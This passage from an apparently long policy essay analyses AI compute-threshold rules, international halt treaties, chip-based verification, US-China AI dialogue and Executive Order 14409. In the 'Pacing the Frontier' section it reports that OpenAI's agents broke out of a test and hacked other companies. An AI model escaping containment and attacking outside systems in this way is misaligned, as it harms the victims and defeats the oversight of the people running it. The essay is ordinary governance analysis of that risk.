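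The draft also limits hardware. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Those chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would need about 15 days to perform 10^22 operations and about four years to perform 10^24.

Because the ban applies to single training runs, Arcadia could still use its 10 units to run more copies of existing models than Belmont could, but it would lose its lead in building better ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this as one of the drawbacks, writing that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". An American official who supports compute rules to keep that lead would have little reason to sign unless he expected to lose it anyway. He might expect that, because Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese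 company would catch up in about six months.

### Could governments sign it for different reasons?

Scher and colleagues mainly fear that people will lose control of AI and that it will kill everyone. They point out that a halt would also reduce mass unemployment, misuse and conflict between states, so people who don't share their main fear could still support it. But their preamble makes this harder by having the parties declare themselves alarmed that superintelligence would lead to the deaths of all people. A government that wanted a halt to protect jobs would have to endorse a prediction it might not believe. An incompletely theorized agreement would omit that declaration.

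Deleting the sentence wouldn't settle when the ban should end. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have had years of success in solving alignment problems, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. They add that leaders may want to deal with unemployment or concentrated power first. The United States and China would initially make up the treaty's Executive Council, and either could block a change to the threshold. Even if researchers solved alignment, a government that liked being level with its rival could refuse to raise the limit.

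Either government could also prevent the limit from falling. The head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This matters because Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, could in a little over four years match one that takes 10^24 today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. In the two-regulator model, this restriction is meant to stop U from falling.

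Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the race threatens freedom more because it could give a handful of people control over superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon.

Another objection is that the treaty leaves the chips in existence, so a state could withdraw and quickly train a forbidden model. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues keep the chips so that people can keep using today's AI, and they rely on inspections and enforcement to deter a breakout. This may not reassure Belmont, which would restart the race with 3 units to Arcadia's 10 if the treaty collapsed.

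Scher and colleagues say governments shouldn't wait until the danger is clearer. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, they argue, officials would have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which would require more intrusive checks. They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

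### Audits above a threshold

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a lighter treaty, in which duties depend on whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. Developers whose models exceed it would need audits of those models, their own security and their risk management. Cloud companies would have to report to regulators and check who their customers are. National AI safety institutes could add other measures to the threshold, since compute alone is an imperfect guide.

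Audits would not limit either state's computing power, so Arcadia could keep its lead as long as its developers passed. For a government that wants both safety and advantage, audits are a much better fit than the MIRI draft. Belmont would gain less relative to its rival, but Arcadia would face more of the early audits if it had more models above the threshold.

The main difficulty is trust in the auditors. *International Agreements on AI Safety* suggests that accredited private bodies could audit security and governance, but Belmont might doubt a favourable report from an Arcadian firm. International inspections could reduce this suspicion, but they would also expose company secrets to foreigners, which a government trying to stay ahead has particular reason to oppose.

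### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked other companies, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories by early August. An unofficial copy of the first day's list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google.

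The letter warns that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing such research. It proposes no compute threshold, duties or inspections, and doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Its supporters wanted different things. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan is better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes people must coordinate a slowdown to survive.

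Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the letter was vague. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean incidents like the recent hacking, while some signatories meant the end of humanity. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI commentator thezvi agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but defends it, because people can support preparing the tools without agreeing on how bad the danger is or whether to act now.

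The request is specific enough to act on, since someone could already fund research on inspections. But the choice of tools could divide the signatories, and it would certainly matter to China. Tim Fist, another commentator on the letter, recommended starting with better government monitoring and stronger enforcement of chip export controls. Monitoring could help two countries keep an agreement, but stronger export controls would help the United States preserve its lead, and Chinese officials might see them as evidence that pacing is meant only for China.

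### What would inspectors have to show?

To check a limit on training runs, each state needs to know where the other's chips are and how they are being used. It also needs to be confident that the other has no large project at an undeclared site. Scher and colleagues think voluntary declarations would fail because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. They propose starting with inspectors inside data centres and looking for other sites through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers.

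*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 technical measures as deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The table shows some of its ratings.

| Measure | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chips a customer rents, and for how long | Deployable now |
| Electricity monitoring | That a site uses enough power for a large cluster | Deployable now |
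| Electricity monitoring with other signals | That the cluster is training AI | Near-term |
| Know-your-customer checks | Who is renting the chips | Near-term |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations each chip has performed | Requires research and development |

Electricity use is good for finding places to inspect, but by itself it can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Nobody has published an estimate of how often it would raise a false alarm. A government needs better evidence before it accuses another of violating a treaty.

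A meter on the chip would come closer to measuring the computation that a FLOP limit restricts. In one design, each chip contains up to 10,000 small security blocks that track an allowance of authorised computation. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, though nobody has worked out how much this would slow the chip down. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training beyond a set amount of compute.

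The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging. Chip companies would probably need 18 months to four years to develop proper meters, and enough data centres would have the new chips about four years after that. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, developers would need only 1/420 to 1/6,600 as much after those five and a half to eight years. States that wanted to cap capability would have to lower their limit by the same factor before the meters were ready to check it.

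*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also finds that, of the methods it lists, the ones treaties most need are the least mature. These include chip meters and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. It argues that, as with nuclear inspections, it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence, even if the hardware doesn't make cheating impossible.

The more a state could gain from a secret lead, the better the evidence of compliance must be. In the Arcadia example, cheating is no longer worthwhile once inspectors catch more than a third of violations in time. If a secret lead were worth 30 instead of 3, they would have to catch more than 93%. A government that expects superintelligence to give its owner decisive power therefore has the strongest reason to want a limit, but it also needs the most reliable inspections before it can trust one.

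### One dialogue with two names

The United States and China have at least agreed to hold government talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping reached the agreement when Trump visited China in May. The two governments had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

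The United States and China seem to have wanted different things from the earlier meeting in Geneva. The United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes China as using the dialogue mainly to steady relations and the United States as using it to manage security risks. One meeting could serve both aims because neither side had to accept a limit.

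After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China used different names for their new dialogue. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the term, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Its spokesman continued to call the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

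Officials can attend the same meeting under either name. The difference would matter more if they had to specify which systems an agreement covered, because "super intelligence" could mean all AI, as Trump uses it, or only the systems that MIRI wants to ban.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. Neither government has announced a compute limit as a topic. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested discussing AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is compatible with a limit but doesn't commit him to one.

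Compute could still come up in the dialogue through trade. Brookings lists the dialogue's relationship to American chip export controls among the issues the two sides need to address. China could reasonably ask why it should discuss shared restraint with a government that already restricts its access to chips.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the governments to notify each other of incidents, not to negotiate comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, presumably based on the harm or the type of intrusion rather than on FLOP.

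Rival states can agree on an incident channel much more easily than on a compute limit. If an AI system accidentally shuts down a hospital in the other country, both governments benefit from establishing quickly that it wasn't an attack, and the call doesn't change either side's computing power. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the United States and China could bear. He noted that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Given those beliefs, the United States will reject an equal cap if it wants to stay ahead, and China will reject a freeze if it wants to overtake the United States.

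## How can a rule be designed to keep supporters who want different things?

A government that dislikes a treaty's compute limit can refuse to sign. Supporters of a domestic compute rule have more room to bargain because they can adjust its details until each gets something they want. How much they can all get depends partly on how many parts of the rule they can adjust separately.

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked on a similar problem in the 1950s. Governments have targets, such as a certain level of employment, and instruments, such as taxes and public spending. He described the economy as a set of equations, fixed the values of the targets and solved for the instruments. His rule is that a government generally needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets.

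### Two targets and one threshold

Suppose officials want reports on 77 models by the end of 2026, and a defender of small firms wants developers to spend a total of 2,400 hours writing them. The total is:

paperwork = hours per model × number of models covered

If each report takes 100 hours, no threshold meets both targets. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover 77 models and require 7,700 hours of paperwork. A threshold of 10^26 would cut the paperwork to 2,400 hours but cover only 24 models. If legislators can also shorten the report, they can meet both targets by setting the threshold at 10^25 and asking for about 31 hours of work per model, or about 2,400 hours in total.

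A second policy instrument helps only if it affects the targets differently from the first. Legislators could cover more models by lowering the threshold or by counting synthetic data. But if each report takes 100 hours, either change would add 100 hours for each extra model, so having both options would be no better than having one.

Tinbergen's rule doesn't apply when the targets move together. If one supporter wants officials to learn about more models and another wants the public to learn about them, a lower threshold with published reports helps both. The rule also doesn't apply when supporters need only a minimum or a maximum. Suppose officials want at least 50 reports, the defender of small firms will accept up to 6,000 hours of paperwork, and each report takes 100 hours. Any threshold that covers between 50 and 60 models then satisfies both. Overlaps like this can disappear as developers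 use more compute and get more out of it.

The rule is about whether a policy can reach its targets, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will vote for the policy. An extra instrument lets supporters make more trades, but it also gives them another point to disagree on.

### One trigger, several duties

A compute threshold determines who a rule applies to, and legislators can choose separately what the rule requires. They can therefore combine duties that appeal to different supporters, since each supporter can value one duty and tolerate the rest. SB 53, for example, includes published safety frameworks for supporters who want transparency, and incident reports and whistleblower protections for those who fear a catastrophe.

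In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) took this separation further by agreeing on a trigger without choosing any duties. They acknowledged that they might disagree about the details, and listed possibilities ranging from disclosure, to a chief risk officer who reports to the company's board, to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power plants. Legislators can't leave the duties open, because a developer has to know whether it must disclose information or undergo inspections.

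A single threshold can't suit every duty equally well. A supporter who wants information would set it low, while most people would want a permit requirement to start much higher. The EU deals with this by using two thresholds, 10^23 FLOP for its lighter duties and 10^25 FLOP for its heavier ones. Each additional threshold gives regulators another instrument, but it may also need its own counting rules.

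Legislators can also drop a duty that some supporters want during negotiations, as California's did when they removed mandatory outside evaluation from SB 53. Supporters who wanted evaluation then had to decide whether the remaining duties were enough reason to vote for the bill.

Even if a rule includes a duty meant to satisfy each supporter, the duties may not achieve what the supporters wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing or proposed law requires developers' safety practices to be adequate for the risks. According to the group, each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. The complaint fits American law better than the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. But it explains why someone who fears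 a catastrophe might be unhappy with SB 53, since a developer can meet its duty to publish a safety framework even if the framework is poor.

### One set of records, with limits on its use

Supporters may want the same information but distrust each other with it. A developer might tell a safety office about weaknesses in its security, but not if trade officials could use the file when reviewing its export licences. The law can require companies to report once and specify who may see the report and what they may use it for.

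President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 contains a limit of this kind. Developers can give the government early access to their models, subject to requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property, use and disclosure (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Trump left officials to write those requirements. Unnamed sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government would store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who had access to them.

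These limits mainly reassure companies, but they also help people who want to prevent a catastrophe, because developers may share more. Suppose a developer thinks government testing is worth $2 million to it and a leak would cost it $50 million. It should take part only if it thinks the chance of a leak is below 4%. The Congressional Research Service points out that the files would attract hackers, so the government may find it hard to promise a risk that low.

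A confidential file doesn't help supporters who want public information, so the law would also have to require a public version. Strict limits on sharing can also hinder safety. If the safety office learned that a foreign agent had stolen a model, it might need permission to tell export-control officials. Legislators could allow sharing in a few defined emergencies.

Limits on use also need someone to enforce them. The order creates no rights that a company can enforce against the government, so if officials misused a developer's information, the developer would need another law to sue under. A statute could let companies sue and could punish officials who break the limits, though a later legislature could repeal it.

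### Who changes the number?

A law's supporters can agree on today's threshold and still want to change it in opposite directions next year, so they must also agree on who will change it and how.

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the EU's thresholds itself. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, notes that the provision mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware efficiency as reasons to do so. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block an amendment. California's SB 53 requires a reassessment every year but gives the reviewers no power to change the threshold, so legislators would have to pass an amendment.

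The law could also set the threshold by an automatic formula, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

| | Who chooses a new number | If supporters can't agree on a change | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Legislators | The old number stays | It becomes outdated |
| Official's discretion | An agency, within limits set by law | The agency decides | The agency does nothing, or changes its priorities after an election |
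| Automatic formula | Nobody, once legislators have agreed on the formula | The number keeps moving | The data are wrong, or one unusual model distorts the result |

A fixed threshold favors supporters who like the effect it has once it is outdated, because they can win by blocking every amendment. Letting an agency adjust the threshold removes this advantage, but supporters have to trust the agency. They could limit the risk by letting officials move the threshold only between, say, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP without a new law, so that each side knows the worst it could expect.

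A formula requires the least trust, so supporters have to settle more of their dispute at the start. The one-tenth formula would currently set the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and raise it as the largest run grows. As in the earlier model, that suits a defender of small firms and a regulator who only wants an early look at the leading models. A regulator who wants to cover every dangerous model would prefer a formula that lowers the threshold as algorithms improve. If the threshold started at 10^26 FLOP and fell by two-thirds each year, it would reach 1.1 × 10^25 after two years.

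The one-tenth formula also lets one company change everyone's duties. If a developer trained one model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and the law would no longer cover any other known model. A formula based on the tenth-largest run would be much steadier. Both formulas need reliable figures, but outsiders can often only estimate how much compute a company has used.

### Large companies instead of large models

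Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that frequent updates can make a compute threshold work. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a much smaller version of its reasoning model o1, which could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed that month, almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. They also expect training compute to become harder to define. For example, if a model keeps learning after its release, lawmakers would have to decide whether running it counts as training it.

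They would regulate the company instead. In their sample text, a developer has duties if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect this test to need fewer updates because leading companies change more slowly than leading models.

The duties could then cover everything the company does. A developer might have to regularly disclose any major new capability in any of its models, so nobody would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The rules could also cover risks that don't come from a model's properties, such as the theft of an algorithm or an employee sabotaging security. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to American financial regulation, where many of a firm's duties depend on features such as its size. Drug regulation starts with the individual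 product, which makes sense because a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous when the manufacturer changes its operations, but a bank's product can suddenly become risky if the bank's procedures fail.

Legislators can also keep the compute threshold and add a company-size test, as California did with SB 53's $500 million revenue cutoff. The law then has, in Tinbergen's terms, one instrument for a model's capability and another for the burden on small firms. The small-business regulator in the earlier model wanted a high threshold only to spare firms that couldn't afford the paperwork. If the revenue cutoff exempts them, he can accept a much lower threshold, which is what the safety regulator wants.

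She has to give something up in return, as four imaginary companies show.

| Company | 10^26 FLOP alone | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | $1 billion in research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer with a model above 10^26, $20 billion in revenue and $8 billion in research spending | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with a model above 10^26, $10 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
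| Start-up with a model above 10^26, no revenue and $1.5 billion in research spending | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Large developer with only smaller reasoning models, $5 billion in revenue and $2 billion in research spending | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Revenue is a poor guide to danger, since investors can fund a very capable model before the company has sold anything. A test based on research spending covers the richer start-up and the maker of small reasoning models, but it still misses the start-up that spends $400 million, whose model could be just as dangerous as theirs.

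A developer might try to evade a size test by dividing its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Accounting may be a harder problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could keep substantial parts of their work from oversight if the rules let them exclude repeated computations and abandoned branches of development. A company that spends $1.05 billion on research could also fall below the threshold by reclassifying $60 million of salaries as customer support.

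The most serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to the risks from models behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules, because some dangers would appear there first. This may satisfy someone who wants information about the newest systems, but the safety regulator would need other laws to cover the risks from small companies.

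Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise in which a developer that has trained any model above 10^26 FLOP takes on duties that apply to the whole company. SB 53, which California enacted later in 2025, takes a fairly similar approach.

Some commitments apply to companies without any numerical test. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, six companies that had signed a White House accord agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They would also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. The accord can include Nvidia, which is better known for chips than for models. But it is voluntary and covers only the companies that sign it.

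### Testing what a model can do

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, people in industry and government mostly agree that the law should single out the most advanced AI systems, but they define these systems differently. A regulator could identify them by testing what they can do instead of measuring the compute used to build them.

Trump chose this approach in Executive Order 14409, which contains no compute figure. He told several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates the models after consulting other officials. Developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing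 it to other trusted partners. They can also help choose those partners.

The order was a compromise between officials who worried about national security and officials who opposed regulation, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The security officials got an early look at powerful models. Their opponents got a voluntary process, a review shorter than the 90 days reportedly allowed in earlier drafts, and a clause stating that nothing in its section authorizes compulsory licensing. The order offers much less to someone who mainly fears biological weapons, because its tests cover only cyber capabilities.

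Officials went through the resulting framework with companies in August. Axios reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, so it could cover a closed model but not an open one with the same test score, even though a developer can withdraw a closed model and can't recall the copies of an open one. Excluding open models makes more sense if the goal is to protect open development than if it is to prevent cyberattacks.

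Tests measure what a safety regulator cares about more directly than compute does, but they are less precise. Suppose officials designate any model that completes at least half of 40 hacking tasks. A model that would complete 45% of such tasks in the long run has about a 32% chance of reaching half on this test, if its results on different tasks are independent. With 400 tasks, the chance falls below 3%. The result may also depend on which tools the testers give the model and how long they let it work.

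Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if duties begin when a developer discovers a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Government testers can reduce this problem, but they need access to the model, and developers can refuse it under the order. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers don't take part. Heim and Koessler's first filter would help if developers above the compute threshold had to accept testing.

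The administration also kept the framework private. Secrecy makes the tests harder to game and may hide which attacks officials know about. But Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry didn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. Supporters of public information therefore got very little. Smaller developers also had a complaint because, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the companies that had seen the framework were mostly large. A coalition from the left and right called for publication, but the framework was still unpublished in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

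Critics from both sides of American politics also dispute that the process is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both call it licensing in practice. The foundation cites the government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and its request that OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the suspension arbitrary because officials had no agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous.

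The order's ban on licensing doesn't rule this out, because it stops officials from treating the section on frontier models as authority for a licence, but they used export law against Anthropic. A writer for the law and policy site Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit system without a basis in statute. That may be true of a formal system, but a developer that fears another sudden order may submit its models for review and never go to court. The supporters who accepted the order because it was voluntary would then have reason to feel cheated.

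### Should a law state its purposes?

Trump's stated policy in Executive Order 14409 is to promote innovation and security by protecting computer systems, guarding American intellectual property and developing the country's AI capabilities. He didn't rank these aims, which probably made the order easier for both groups of officials to accept.

A bill that would pass without ranking its purposes can fail if it ranks them. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a legislature of 100 members. Thirty members support it because they fear a catastrophe, 25 because they want to protect the country's lead in AI, and 20 because they want public information. The other 25 oppose it. If the bill doesn't rank these purposes, it passes with 75 votes. If its sponsors add that safety comes before national advantage, and the 25 members who want to protect the country's lead withdraw their support, it fails with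 50.

The case for a ranking is that officials and judges will otherwise choose one. The 25 members might vote for an unranked law and then find that the agency puts safety first anyway. It would have been better for them to lose the argument before the vote, when they could still ask for something in return.

But a ranking may give less guidance than its supporters hope. Suppose the NSA finds that a new model is very good at spotting flaws in hospital software. Releasing it quickly would help hospitals fix the flaws, and delaying it would keep it away from attackers. A law that put security before innovation wouldn't settle when to release the model, because there are security arguments for both options.

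It is hard for a rule to stay completely silent about its purpose if officials can update its threshold, because they need some reason to raise or lower it. Listing factors for them to consider, as the AI Act does, may settle little. Better algorithms give the Commission a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper hardware gives it a reason to raise it to spare smaller firms. If both happen in the same year, the Commission still has to decide whether safety or the burden on small firms matters more.

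Legislators could instead state a purpose for each duty. They might write that incident reports exist to detect dangerous models, and that the revenue test exists to spare small firms. That would give a judge some guidance on interpreting "incident" without making legislators rank the aims of the whole law. Legislators could also state a priority only for the decisions where a conflict is most likely. If the imaginary bill put safety first only when officials consider suspending a model, perhaps 10 members would leave instead of all 25, and the bill would pass with 65 votes.

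If even that would lose too many votes, the law could require officials to publish the purpose behind each major decision. Supporters would then find out fairly early which aims officials were giving less weight, and could ask for an amendment while they still had the votes to pass one.
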